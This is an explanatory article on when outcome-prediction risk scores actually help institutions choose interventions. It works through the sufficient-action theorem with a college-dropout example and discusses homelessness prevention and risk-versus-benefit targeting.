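# Actionability of outcome predictions: why a risk score needs a decision before it can improve an outcome

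## What has to happen between a prediction and a better outcome?

An outcome prediction model uses what an institution knows about a person now to estimate how likely a later event is. Hospitals use such models to find patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Judges see estimates of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date if released, lenders see the chance of default, and colleges see the chance that a student will drop out. A person's risk score is the number the model gives them, usually the probability of the bad outcome. These scores are now common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which more than 60% of people in the United States lived in places whose courts used risk assessment tools before trial.

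Institutions adopt these models to reduce deaths or dropouts. For a risk score to help, someone has to see it and act differently because of it, and the action has to work for the person being scored. Actionability usually means how much a prediction helps with that choice of action. Researchers have argued since about 2015 over when predictions help with it, and they don't all define actionability the same way.

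### One student, from records to outcome

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a college official whose job is to get more first-year students to return for a second year. Halfway through the autumn term, the college has a student's midterm grades. It could also find out whether the student works long hours in a job, how the student does on a diagnostic calculus test, and whether the parents went to college. A model trained on earlier cohorts turns the records into a score, say a 40% chance of leaving (all percentages here are made up for illustration). The college labels everyone above 30% "at risk", so the student's name goes on a list. An adviser opens the list and can offer financial aid, arrange calculus tutoring, or do nothing. The outcome is whether the student returns the next autumn.

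Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, give each of these steps a letter. The records are X. The score is R, defined as R(X) = E[Y | X], the average outcome among people with the same records. The label is an "assessment", written Ŷ, and it is often just a cut: Ŷ = 1 if R(X) is above some threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The adviser's choice is the decision, D. The outcome is Y, which here equals 1 if the student leaves and 0 if the student returns. So the path runs

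X → R → Ŷ → D → Y

and a last letter, Z, stands for the policy change, meaning the college's move from advising without scores to advising with them.

Besides installing the software, Z includes the college's decisions about which students get a score, who sees it, how many risk levels there are, what help is available, and what guidance the adviser gets about using the score. Raji and colleagues mention a state law that requires judges to follow a risk tool's recommendation or file a reason for departing from it. Another state could use the same tool but let judges ignore it, and the results might be very different.

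If a score can affect outcomes only through decisions, it can fail in two places. A college adviser who sees a student's score may do what they would have done anyway, or may act differently but choose something that doesn't help. A college with the first problem needs a better list or a better-briefed adviser, while one with the second needs a better tutoring programme. Research tends to examine one step between score and outcome at a time. On pretrial risk tools, for instance, benchmark studies compare scores with later arrests, laboratory studies look at how people respond to a score, and social scientists estimate how detention affects a defendant's later life.

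### What the usual measures of accuracy cover

Developers mostly report how well R matches Y, and they do so in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures discrimination, which is how well the scores rank people. It is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen student who left than to a randomly chosen student who stayed, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Halving every score would not change the AUC, because it depends only on their order.

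A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match what happens. Of the students who score 40%, about 40 in every 100 should turn out to leave. Halving every score would ruin calibration. Our student's 40% would become 20%, below the college's line, and the adviser would never see the name. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment, and recommends reporting calibration alongside the AUC and a measure of clinical usefulness. *From explainability to clinical actionability*, a review of AI in hormone diseases, gives a medical example. Whether a doctor should biopsy a thyroid nodule depends on whether a calibrated risk crosses the biopsy threshold, and a classifier's AUC alone isn't enough to decide that.

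The threshold comes from outside the model. It may reflect how many students the adviser has time to see, such as 200, or a judgement about how many unnecessary meetings are acceptable to prevent one dropout.

### Two students with the same score

None of these measures involves D. Suppose two students both score 40%, and both scores are exactly right. One works long hours and has no time to study. The other never learned the calculus that the first-year courses assume. These are latent states, meaning conditions that affect the outcome, that an action may change, and that the college doesn't observe unless it looks for them. The table gives each student's chance of leaving under each choice.

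| | Nothing | Financial aid | Calculus tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works long hours | 40% | 20% | 38% |
| Missing calculus | 40% | 38% | 18% |

An adviser who sees only the scores, and knows that the two kinds of student are equally common, does best by sending both to tutoring, which lowers their average chance of leaving to 28%. An adviser who also knows which kind each student is can give aid to one and tutoring to the other, which lowers the average to 19%. Knowing this does not improve the forecast, because each student's risk without help is 40%.

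In practice, the measurement that best predicts an outcome is often not the best guide to action. Midterm grades predict well because they reflect a student's job, calculus and family background all at once, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to which help to offer. The calculus test is a weaker predictor but more useful to the adviser. Parents' education may improve the forecast, but the college can't change how much education parents have. Liu, Barocas and colleagues also prove when a forecast of the outcome is enough by itself.

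Statisticians describe the columns of the table with potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen to a person with the action, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. Baseline risk is the probability that Y(0) is the bad outcome, here 40% for both students. The treatment effect is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Because Y = 1 means leaving, an action that helps has a negative effect. The effect of aid is −20 percentage points for the student with the job and −2 for the other. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the average over everyone, and the conditional average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], is the average over people with the same records X.

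Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person. If a student received aid, the college can't see what that student would have done that autumn without it. The college can check its forecasts by waiting to see who leaves, but it can't check a treatment effect student by student. It has to compare groups instead, ideally groups it formed at random. Even with a model that had an AUC near 1 and perfect calibration, the college would still have only the "Nothing" column of the table.

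### The umbrella, the rain dance and the drug

Sometimes a prediction alone is enough to make a decision. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two hypothetical decisions. A policymaker facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which calls for a causal study of whether dances bring rain. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, which calls only for a forecast.

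Their algebra separates the two. Let π(D, Y) be the payoff from decision D when the outcome is Y. (They write X₀ for the decision; D keeps the letters consistent here.) The effect of the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂D)

The first term is the decision's direct effect on the payoff, with the outcome held fixed. For an umbrella, this effect depends on whether it rains, so the decision-maker has to predict the outcome, Y. The second term is the effect on the payoff from changing the outcome, which depends on the decision's causal effect on the outcome, ∂Y/∂D. The second term is zero for an umbrella because umbrellas don't affect the weather, and the first is zero for a rain dance because it could keep people dry only by changing whether it rains.

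"Prediction Policy Problems" (Kleinberg et al., 2015) uses the example of hip and knee replacement among older Americans. Surgery costs around $15,000 and requires months of painful recovery, so it pays off only if the patient lives long enough to enjoy the new joint. The paper uses insurance claims from before the operation to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after it. It leaves out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused them, and the prediction had to be of a risk that surgery doesn't affect. Among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that window. In the paper's simulation, giving those operations to eligible patients of middling risk instead would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million.

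Liu, Raji and colleagues later contrasted the umbrella decision with a physician's decision about whether to prescribe a drug. In the physician's case, the patient's recovery is both the outcome a model would predict and the outcome the drug is supposed to change. If a model predicts a 70% chance of death without treatment, the drug could still halve that risk, leave it unchanged, or raise it. Anyone can use last year's weather records to work out how dry a given umbrella rule would have kept them, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the rain. Past patients' records don't allow the same calculation, because they show each patient's outcome only under the treatment that patient received.

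Our student's case is much closer to the drug example than to the umbrella example, though social programmes sometimes come close to the umbrella. In Los Angeles County, researchers predict who is about to become homeless so that outreach workers can offer them cash. If the cash prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who would otherwise face it, then most of the problem is finding those people. The claim that cash has this effect is causal and needs evidence.

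### How the question developed, 2015 to 2023

Kleinberg and colleagues wanted economists, who tended to treat every policy question as a causal one, to take prediction more seriously. They listed bail decisions, health inspections and help for high-risk youth as further candidates for prediction. The economist Susan Athey replied in *Science* in 2017 with *Beyond Prediction*, an article about the gaps between making a prediction and making a decision. She later explained in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) that the people most at risk may not be those who would benefit most from help, and that telling the two groups apart takes experiments or something close to them. *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot* (Chipman, 2017) reports one of her examples, in which a firm was trying to keep its customers and only half of those at high risk of leaving were also among those on whom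 an offer worked best.

Athey also discussed joint replacement, arguing that predictions of death can identify patients who should not have the operation, but that ranking the remaining patients by how much they would gain is harder. Kleinberg and colleagues had already checked whether the patients most likely to die might also gain the most, using signs such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, and found no real difference by risk. That supports their claim about futile operations but doesn't show how to rank the remaining patients by benefit.

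For *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 education researchers and practitioners, each about one machine learning paper on education. Twelve raised the gap between predicting and intervening. "You don't improve things by predicting them better," one full professor told them. An assistant professor described researchers working hard to raise an AUC from 61% to 62% when nobody had anything to offer the students concerned. Another pointed out that if a public school can't find good teachers, it can do little with a prediction that a student has a 97% chance of dropping out. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so 12 out of 15 is not a measure of opinion in the field. The full professor also acknowledged that better predictions can somewhat improve a working programme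 that already uses them.

Several interviewees feared that scores could do harm. A teacher who sees a student's poor odds may give more time to others, and a student labelled "at risk" may lose heart. The second case is a problem for the view that scores affect outcomes only through decisions, because no adviser has acted yet. That view probably still holds if showing someone their score counts as an action, which might itself do harm.

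### What "actionable" means

The interviewees used "actionable" for information that lets someone take a helpful action. One of them, an associate professor, contrasted telling a student "you're in the 10th percentile" with saying that the college is worried about absences. Other fields have narrower or simply different uses:

- In cancer genomics, a mutation is actionable if there is a treatment associated with it, such as a drug that blocks the mutated enzyme.
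- Liu, Barocas and colleagues give a measurement an "action value": the expected gain, after costs, from choosing the best action in light of it.
- Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Making machine learning matter to clinicians*, compare a model with the clinician's judgement alone, and propose measuring how much uncertainty it removes.
- Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, want an alert to lead promptly to a definite action that the team was not already planning. They imagine a near-perfect warning that an intensive care patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. The patient looks well and is already under close watch, so the staff have nothing to do with it.
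- "Actionable recourse", which *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) discusses, concerns changes a person can feasibly make to get a different decision out of a model. A loan applicant might manage that without becoming any likelier to repay.
- In research on explaining AI systems to their users, even a change of mind can count. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) catalogues 60 actions that an explanation may enable, and 30 of them are changes in the user's mental state.

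Here, actionability means how much a prediction helps someone choose an action that improves the outcome. It depends on where the model is used as well as on the model itself. The same dropout score may be useful at a college with tutors, bursaries and an adviser who knows which students have jobs, but useless at one that can only send a letter.

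## When is predicting the outcome enough to choose the right action?

A forecast of the outcome is enough when one action works for everyone who would otherwise do badly. Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove a precise version of this in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*. They also prove a converse, that without such an action, some other measurement would lead to better choices than even a perfect forecast. Both proofs rely on a model with strong assumptions, and real programmes meet some of these better than others.

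### States, measurements and actions

The planner, the paper's term for the decision-maker, deals with people one at a time. Each person has latent states X₁, …, Xₛ that the planner can't see. The outcome Y depends on the states through a function g, which the planner knows. In this model Y = 1 is the good outcome, so it means the student returns, whereas for the dropout score it meant leaving.

To learn about a person, the planner can take up to B of the possible measurements M₁, …, Mₙ, each of which depends on the states in its own way. A college with B = 1 might have to choose between a calculus test and a question about paid work.

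After seeing the result, the planner takes at most one action, which sets one state to a chosen value. For example, [X₂ ← 1] sets X₂ to 1 regardless of its previous value, as tutoring might if X₂ stands for knowing calculus. Each action a has a cost c(a), and doing nothing has zero cost.

Liu and colleagues give every measurement two values. Its prediction value is

V_predict(M) = −E[ℓ(h*(M), Y)]

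where ℓ is the loss from a wrong prediction and h* is the prediction rule with the lowest average loss. If each wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1, the prediction value is minus the error rate, and a perfect predictor gets 0.

Its action value is

V_act(M) = E[u(Yᵃ)] − E[u(Y)] − E[c(a)], with a = a*(M)

Here u is the planner's utility from an outcome, and Yᵃ is the outcome after action a. For each possible result of M, the policy a* selects the action with the highest expected gain after costs. The action value is therefore the average improvement from making the best use of M, minus the average cost. It can't be negative, because the planner can always do nothing. Costs and outcomes are measured in the same unit, so if a good outcome is worth 1 and an action costs 0.2, the cost of five actions equals the value of one good outcome.

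*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines a related quantity, the "value of prediction". It is the drop in expected loss when a decision-maker who sees information X uses what X implies about Y, instead of treating Y as unrelated to X. The definition assumes the action doesn't change Y, so it suits the umbrella decision. Action value also covers decisions meant to change Y, such as prescribing a drug.

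### A worked example with two states

The paper's example has two states, X₁ and X₂, and a person does well only if both are good (Y = X₁ ∧ X₂). Each state is bad with probability p = 0.25, independently of the other. In a college with 1,600 students, for instance, X₁ = 1 could mean that a student has time to study, and X₂ = 1 that the student knows calculus.

| | Knows calculus (X₂ = 1) | Missing calculus (X₂ = 0) |
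|---|---|---|
| Has time (X₁ = 1) | 900 | 300 |
| Overworked (X₁ = 0) | 300 | 100 |

Without help, only the 900 students with neither problem return. Financial aid sets X₁ to 1 and tutoring sets X₂ to 1, but each student can get only one of them. The college could therefore keep up to 600 of the 700 students who would otherwise leave, but not the 100 who have both problems.

The college can make one yes-or-no measurement per student. Liu and colleagues compare three:

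- Y itself, which amounts to a perfect forecast of who will return.
- X₁, whether the student has time to study.
- "X₁ good, X₂ bad", which they call a pivotal measurement. A yes means that the student has time but lacks calculus, so tutoring is certain to change the outcome.

Used as a predictor, Y is correct for all 1,600 students. With X₁, the best rule is to predict that students with time will return and the others will leave. This is wrong only for the 300 who have time but lack calculus, so its accuracy is 1,300/1,600, or 81.25%. With the pivotal measurement, a yes means that the student will certainly leave. Of the 1,300 students with a no, 900 will return, so the best rule is to predict that all 1,300 will return. This is wrong for 400 students, so its accuracy is 75%.

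(The paper prints these accuracies as the values of −V_predict, which is a sign slip. By its own definition, the prediction values are 0, −0.1875 and −0.25. The order is the same.)

Now suppose each action costs 0.2.

With Y, the college knows which 700 students will leave but not why. Aid and tutoring would each rescue 300 of them, so the college picks one, say tutoring, for all 700. This rescues 300 students and costs 0.2 × 700 = 140, for a net gain of 160. Dividing by 1,600 students gives an action value of 0.10.

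With X₁, the college gives aid to the 400 overworked students, which rescues 300 and costs 80, for a net gain of 220. It also tutors the 1,200 who have time, because 300 of them lack calculus. The tutoring rescues 300 and costs 240, for a net gain of 60. The total net gain is 280, or 0.175 per student.

With the pivotal measurement, the college tutors the 300 students whose result is yes, which rescues all of them and costs 60, for a net gain of 240. It gives aid to the other 1,300, which rescues 300 and costs 260, for a net gain of 40. The total net gain is again 280, or 0.175 per student.

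At a cost of 0.5 per student, tutoring everyone who will leave would cost 350 and rescue 300 students, so a college that knows only Y does nothing. If it knows X₁, it still gives aid to the overworked students, for a net gain of 300 − 200 = 100, but stops tutoring the rest. With the pivotal measurement, it still tutors the 300 students whom tutoring would rescue, for a net gain of 300 − 150 = 150, and leaves the others alone.

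| Measurement | Accuracy as a predictor | Action value at cost 0.2 | Action value at cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 100% | 0.10 | 0 |
| X₁ | 81.25% | 0.175 | 0.0625 |
| X₁ good, X₂ bad | 75% | 0.175 | 0.094 |

For any p below 0.5, with q = 1 − p, the formulas are:

- V_act(Y) = max(0, pq − (1 − q²)c)
- V_act(X₁) = max(0, pq − pc) + max(0, pq − qc)
- V_act(pivotal) = pq(1 − c) + max(0, pq − (1 − pq)c), for costs up to 1

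### Why the ranking reverses

Y groups together students who need aid, students who need tutoring, and students neither would help, so a college that knows only Y has to treat them all alike. The pivotal measurement is a poor predictor because its "no" group mixes 900 students who will return with 400 who won't. But everyone in its "yes" group needs the same thing, and the college knows what that is.

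When actions are expensive, how often they work matters most. Tutoring everyone who will leave works for 300 in 700 (43%), aid for the overworked works for 300 in 400 (75%), and tutoring the pivotal group always works. Each measurement stops being useful when the cost of acting reaches its success rate, which is why Y, at 43%, has no action value at a cost of 0.5.

When actions cost little, it matters more how many students get the help they need. At a cost of 0.2, a college that uses Y rescues 300 students, while one that uses X₁ or the pivotal measurement rescues 600. These two measurements tie because at that cost the college gives something to all 1,600 students, including the 900 who would have returned anyway.

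More accuracy can therefore make a model less useful. Suppose the college's risk model uses only X₁. It predicts a 0% chance of returning for overworked students and a 75% chance for everyone else, so an adviser can tell from the score who is overworked. Replacing it with a perfect forecast would raise accuracy from 81.25% to 100% but lower the action value, at a cost of 0.2, from 0.175 to 0.10.

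### Sufficient actions

Liu and colleagues generalise the example to any yes-or-no outcome determined by yes-or-no states. They call an action sufficient if it secures the good outcome for every combination of states that can occur. In the example, no action is sufficient. If students needed only one of the two states to be good (Y = X₁ or X₂), financial aid would be sufficient, because even a student without calculus would return after getting it.

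A weaker condition is that for each person headed for a bad outcome, some single action would make the outcome good, though the action may differ from person to person. The paper calls such an outcome fully improvable. One example is the parity function, where Y = 1 if an odd number of states are good. Changing any one state turns a bad outcome into a good one, but whether to raise or lower a given state depends on the person, so no action is sufficient.

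For more ordinary outcomes, where improving a state never does harm, the two conditions coincide as long as every combination of states can occur. The reason is that an action that rescues the person for whom every state is bad also rescues everyone else, and if no single action rescues that person, no sufficient action exists. A real case can therefore be checked quickly by looking at that person alone.

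By Theorem 4.2 (Theorem 2 in the conference version), if a sufficient action exists, no measurement has a higher action value than Y at any cost. If no sufficient action exists, some measurement has a higher action value than Y for costs below 1.

To prove the second part, suppose the best single action for people with Y = 0 rescues only some of them. We can define a new measurement that flags only the people this action rescues. The planner can then rescue the same people without taking the actions that would have failed. In the example, the best action is tutoring, and the new measurement is the pivotal one.

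The first part holds because no planner can do better than to rescue everyone who would otherwise do badly and spend nothing on anyone else. When the action is sufficient, knowing Y lets the planner do this.

The strict inequality in the second part holds only if acting has a cost above zero, a condition the theorem omits. Suppose the only students who leave are 300 who only lack calculus and 100 who lack calculus and are also overworked. If tutoring is free, a college that sees Y can tutor all 400 and lose nothing on the 100 it can't rescue, so no measurement does better. The inequality also requires at least one person whom a single action would rescue. Otherwise, every measurement has an action value of zero.

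In a 2024 summary for general readers, Lydia T. Liu, the paper's first author, wrote that people who rely on outcome prediction to improve outcomes are assuming that a sufficient action exists. Liu, Raji and colleagues later wrote that prediction is "adequate" for targeting only if a sufficient action exists. The theorem proves a weaker claim, that without a sufficient action Y isn't the best possible measurement, though it may still be useful. At a cost of 0.2 per student, a college that measures nothing does best to help nobody, because giving all 1,600 students the same action would cost 320 and rescue 300. A perfect forecast improves on that by 160 students.

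### Combining a forecast with other measurements

Colleges usually know more about a student than a single score. Theorem 4.3 covers a planner with a budget of several measurements, one of which is Y. Suppose Y sometimes affects the decision, meaning that for some result of the other measurements the planner acts when Y = 0. If the chosen action isn't sufficient among people with that result, the planner could get a higher action value by replacing Y with another measurement.

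The proof is similar to the last one. The replacement equals Y, except that it is also 1 for people whom the chosen action would fail to rescue. The planner therefore stops spending money on them. The gain is their share of the population times the cost of an action, so this theorem also requires that cost to be above zero.

In the example, suppose the college measures X₁ and Y, and each intervention costs 0.2. It gives aid to the 400 overworked students, which nets 220, and tutors the 300 who have time but will leave, which nets 240. The total is 460, an action value of 0.2875 per student. Replacing Y with a measurement that excludes the 100 students with both problems from aid would save 20 and raise the action value to 0.30, the same as measuring X₁ and X₂ directly.

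That improvement is small, whereas adding Y to X₁ raised the total from 280 to 460. So a forecast that is a poor guide to action by itself can be almost the best possible second measurement once the college knows something about the cause. At a cost of 0.5 the difference is larger, 0.156 compared with 0.1875.

Liu and colleagues also show that a forecast can belong to the best set of measurements even when no action is sufficient overall. Suppose no student has both problems, and the college measures Y and whether "X₁ good, X₂ bad" is true. If a student will leave and the second measurement is "no", the student must be overworked, so aid is sufficient for that group.

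### Pivotal measurements in practice

The theorems guarantee that a better measurement exists, but not that anyone can make it. The full version of the paper suggests some real measurements that may be close to pivotal.

The US government gives Federal Pell grants to undergraduates with exceptional financial need. According to Liu and colleagues, recipients must also be in good academic standing. So if a student has a Pell grant, money is probably a problem and academic preparation probably isn't, which points to financial help. The paper offers this as an illustration and has no data on whether Pell recipients gain more from extra aid than other students do. A college would have to check this, because recipients already get some help with money.

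The medical examples are stronger. A cough may come from COVID or a common cold, but loss of taste and smell is much more distinctive of COVID. Early Lyme disease often causes a bull's-eye rash, erythema migrans, which the paper describes as a better indication for treatment than a blood test. Like a yes on the pivotal measurement, the rash makes the choice of treatment clear. But not every Lyme patient gets it, so its absence leaves the doctor with most of the original uncertainty.

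Some inherited gene markers indicate that a person is likely to become ill later, but typically no drug targets them. A hospital can use these markers to forecast illness more accurately and still have no treatment to choose.

### Los Angeles: one payment for many problems

Homelessness prevention in Los Angeles County may come close to a case where predicting the outcome is enough to choose the action. The county's Homelessness Prevention Unit started in 2021. A model built by the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, uses linked county records to list people at high risk of losing their housing. Staff contact people on the list and offer them money and a case manager for four to six months. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of $6,469 in financial help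 per participant and a total cost of a little over $12,000 per household.

The money can go towards rent, utilities, food, transport, furniture or debts. One person may be behind on rent while another can't repair a car needed for work, and the same payment can solve either problem. The participant and the case manager work out which problem the person has after enrolment, so the programme needs the model only to find people.

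*Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026), a study of prevention programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area, cites recent research which found that temporary financial help for at-risk households reduces entries into homelessness on average. A sufficient action would have to work for nearly everyone, which is a much stronger requirement.

Early results from Los Angeles suggest that the programme doesn't meet this condition. Blackwell and colleagues followed 1,620 people whom the county referred for outreach between May 2022 and February 2023, before the formal trial, and compared the 335 who enrolled with the rest over 18 months. After adjustment for differences in their records, 1.8% of those who enrolled used a shelter or had contact with street outreach, compared with 6.2% of the others. On a broader measure, which counted any record of homelessness in benefits, health or homelessness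 data, the figures were 26.6% and 30.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The comparison was not randomised, and someone in the middle of an eviction may be both harder to reach and more likely to become homeless, which would make the programme look better than it is. A further analysis partly avoids this problem because managers assigned people to case managers at random, within groups based on household type and language. People whose case managers had higher enrolment rates did better, but those case managers may also have been better at other parts of the job.

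Whatever the true effect, more than a quarter of the people who enrolled still had a record of homelessness within 18 months. That measure is broad, but a sufficient action would have brought that share close to zero. The forecast is also far from perfect, since roughly seven in ten of those who didn't enrol had no such record.

In the model, actions also always take effect, but only 21% of the people staff tried to enrol in this period joined the programme. The rate rose to 35% during the formal trial, after the unit created a specialist outreach team and made other changes. How much homelessness the programme prevents is still unknown. The trial began in February 2023, and its results should arrive in 2027.

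### If the causal model is unknown

The planner in the model knows how the states produce the outcome and what each action does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge is hard to obtain in general. They suggest that experts may have parts of it, as clinicians know how some drugs work, and leave the case of partial knowledge as an open question.

Raji and colleagues write that simple prediction is enough when decision-makers know exactly how their decisions change outcomes. This is consistent with the example if "prediction" can mean predicting a latent state. The college knows exactly what tutoring does, but even a perfect forecast of Y is not its best guide. It needs to predict who lacks calculus, and it can train a model to do that instead of predicting who will leave.

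Without causal knowledge, a forecast of Y still can't separate people who will do badly for different reasons, and the planner may no longer be able to find a better measurement. The measurement in the proof flags people who would do badly without the action and well with it, but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. An institution has to use substitutes, such as a calculus test, and estimate how much the action helps people with each result.

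Estimates of treatment effects can be poor enough to change the ranking. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) compares ranking people by estimated treatment effect with ranking them by estimated baseline risk. Even if the treatment effect is the right basis for ranking, ranking by baseline risk can work better when baseline risk explains much of the variation in effects and is easier to estimate.

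### If states and effects come in degrees

The theorems cover only states that are either good or bad. Liu and colleagues defend this restriction by pointing out that a patient either has a mutation or doesn't, and a student either graduates on time or doesn't. They leave real-valued states to future work.

A forecast can be enough to choose the right action even when the action only lowers the risk of a bad outcome. Suppose a drug halves every patient's risk of death, and its drawbacks are as bad as a 10-point rise in that risk. Many treated patients still die, but a physician needs to know only each patient's risk without treatment, and should treat everyone whose risk is above 20%. The forecast is enough here because there is only one action to consider and its benefit depends only on the baseline risk.

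*When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* uses the term monotonicity for a looser version of this condition, in which the expected effect never falls as the score rises. If it holds, treating people above a threshold is the best use of that score, although other information might still improve the choice. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) also studies when a score such as a baseline outcome ranks people correctly for treatment. With two or more possible actions, a correct ranking isn't enough to choose between them. The two students both had a 40% risk of leaving but needed different help.

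### If people can receive more than one action

The ranking in the example depends most on the rule of one action per person. Suppose the college may give a student both aid and tutoring, at a cost of 0.2 each, and that together they keep every student who would otherwise leave. A college that sees Y can give both to all 700 who would leave at a cost of 280, for a net gain of 420, or 0.2625 per student. The perfect forecast is then the best single measurement, since the highest total net gain is now 300 with X₁ and still 280 with the pivotal measurement.

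That advantage disappears when help is expensive. If each action costs 0.5, the pair costs as much as a returning student is worth, so Y is worth nothing again, while the pivotal measurement is still worth 150. Y and the pivotal measurement are worth the same when each action costs about 0.36. Offering every action together acts as a sufficient action, but a forecast is the best guide only if that package is cheap enough compared with finding out what each person needs. This complication doesn't arise in the first part of Theorem 4.2, which assumes that every action costs the same.

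When a programme acts in stages, measuring can help more than once. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies systems that choose at each step whether to measure a latent state, when measuring may cause some harm later. Knowing the state can improve later decisions and reduce the data the system needs to learn a good policy.

In a staged programme the planner also has to choose when to act, and the best time to predict may be the wrong time to intervene. *Constructing Evidence-Based Tailoring Variables for Adaptive Interventions* (2025) discusses a treatment with an app, where people who aren't doing well can get a "rescue" treatment. App use in week 4 may predict the final result better than use in week 2 because it is closer to the end, but a rescue treatment started then may help less than one started earlier. The paper recommends looking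 for the earliest time at which the prediction is good enough.

### If there isn't enough help for everyone

The planner in the model helps everyone for whom the expected gain exceeds the cost. When the number of places is fixed, a place given to someone it doesn't help is unavailable to someone it would, so it matters more that each action works, even if the action costs little. If the college in the example had 300 tutoring or aid places, choosing at random among the students who will leave would keep about 129 of them from leaving. Choosing among the overworked students would keep 225, and choosing from the pivotal group would keep all 300.

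A sufficient action benefits everyone who would otherwise do badly equally, so it makes no difference which of them receive it. In Los Angeles, demand exceeds what the programme can provide, so staff select people for outreach at random (California Policy Lab, 2024). If the payments prevented homelessness for everyone on the list who would otherwise become homeless, ranking those people by how much they would benefit would be no better than choosing among them at random.

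## Should help go to those at highest risk or to those it would help most?

When there isn't enough help for everyone, most institutions with a risk score start with the people at highest risk and work down until the places run out. If the help works better for some people than for others, they could instead rank people by how much it would lower their risk, though that is harder to estimate.

Liu and colleagues, in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out both policies as formulas. With Y = 1 as the bad outcome again, they are:

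- the risk rule: help a person if E[Y(0) | X] > t
- the benefit rule: help a person if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

The expression E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] for the benefit suits an outcome that people want more of. The threshold t generally differs between the two rules. An institution that wants to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible with a fixed number of places does best with the benefit rule, with t set so that the places are just filled. The risk rule doesn't use Y(1), so it selects the same people whether or not the programme works.

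### A college with four groups of students

Suppose a college has four groups of 100 students and is considering two kinds of help. Mentoring does most for students in the middle of the risk range, while a bursary cuts every student's chance of leaving by a quarter. (The numbers are made up.)

| Group | Chance of leaving without help | Reduction from mentoring | Reduction from a bursary |
|---|---|---|---|
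| A | 80% | 5 points | 20 points |
| B | 60% | 20 points | 15 points |
| C | 40% | 15 points | 10 points |
| D | 10% | 2 points | 2.5 points |

With 100 mentoring places, a college that follows the risk rule gives them all to group A and keeps 5 students who would have left. If it follows the benefit rule, it gives them to group B and keeps 20. With 200 places, it keeps 25 students under the risk rule (groups A and B) and 35 under the benefit rule (groups B and C). With 300 places, it mentors groups A, B and C under either rule and keeps 40.

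Under either rule, the bursary goes to the same students, however many places there are, because its benefit rises with risk (the monotonicity condition). Whether benefit rises with risk depends on the kind of help, and the college can't tell from the risk score.

### Reminding students to apply for aid

American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, ran a trial with 25,167 community college students who had not renewed by February. A random half got extra emails and texts, one of which said that many people finish the application in 30 minutes or less. The other half got only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share of students who filed by the priority deadline of 30 June from 37% to 43%.

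Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used these data to ask which students the colleges should have reminded if they could remind only half. They didn't need another trial because the reminders had gone out at random. Any half of the students included some who got reminders and some who didn't, and comparing the two groups showed how much reminders helped that half. To keep a student's own result from affecting that student's rank, they ranked each tenth of the students using models fitted to the other nine tenths.

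| Which half gets reminders | Share of the full gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to file without one | Less than a third |
| Students picked at random | 50% |
| Students with the largest effects, as estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| Students with the largest effects, as estimated from their predicted chance of filing | 75% |

Sending reminders first to the students least likely to file, as the risk rule does, worked worse than picking students at random. Starting with the students most likely to file worked much better, and when many reminders were sent it even beat the causal forest, a machine learning method that looks for groups whose responses to a treatment differ. Athey and colleagues think that students who were unlikely to file were also unlikely to be persuaded by something as weak as a text message. Some of these students had also dropped out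 during the year, and reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

The best-performing model was also simple. It predicts each student's chance of filing without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing (the chance of filing divided by the chance of not filing) by the same number. If that number is 1.28, for instance, a reminder raises a student's chance of filing from 37% to 43%, or from 50% to 56%, but only from 5% to 6.3%, or from 95% to 96%. A college using this model would therefore first remind students whose chance of filing without a reminder is near 50%.

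The 95% confidence intervals for the causal forest (60% to 77%) and the simple model (67% to 84%) overlap, so the simple model's advantage is less certain than the risk rule's failure. The outcome is also modest, since the deadline wasn't binding and filing on time doesn't guarantee that a student stays in college. But before the trial, the colleges could have made a plausible case for starting at either end of the list, and they needed the trial to learn which end was wrong.

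Ascarza (2018), whom Athey and colleagues cite, found that a customer retention programme also did considerably worse when it chose people by their predicted risk of leaving than when it chose them by their estimated response to the programme.

### Why risk is easier to estimate

A risk model needs only records of what happened to people without the help. An institution may have these before a programme starts, although earlier help can distort them. Estimating the benefit takes much more data, because the institution has to work out how the effect varies between kinds of people. Even with data on 25,167 students, the causal forest exaggerated this variation. When it predicted that reminders would help one group 10 points more than another, the real difference was typically about 6 to 8.

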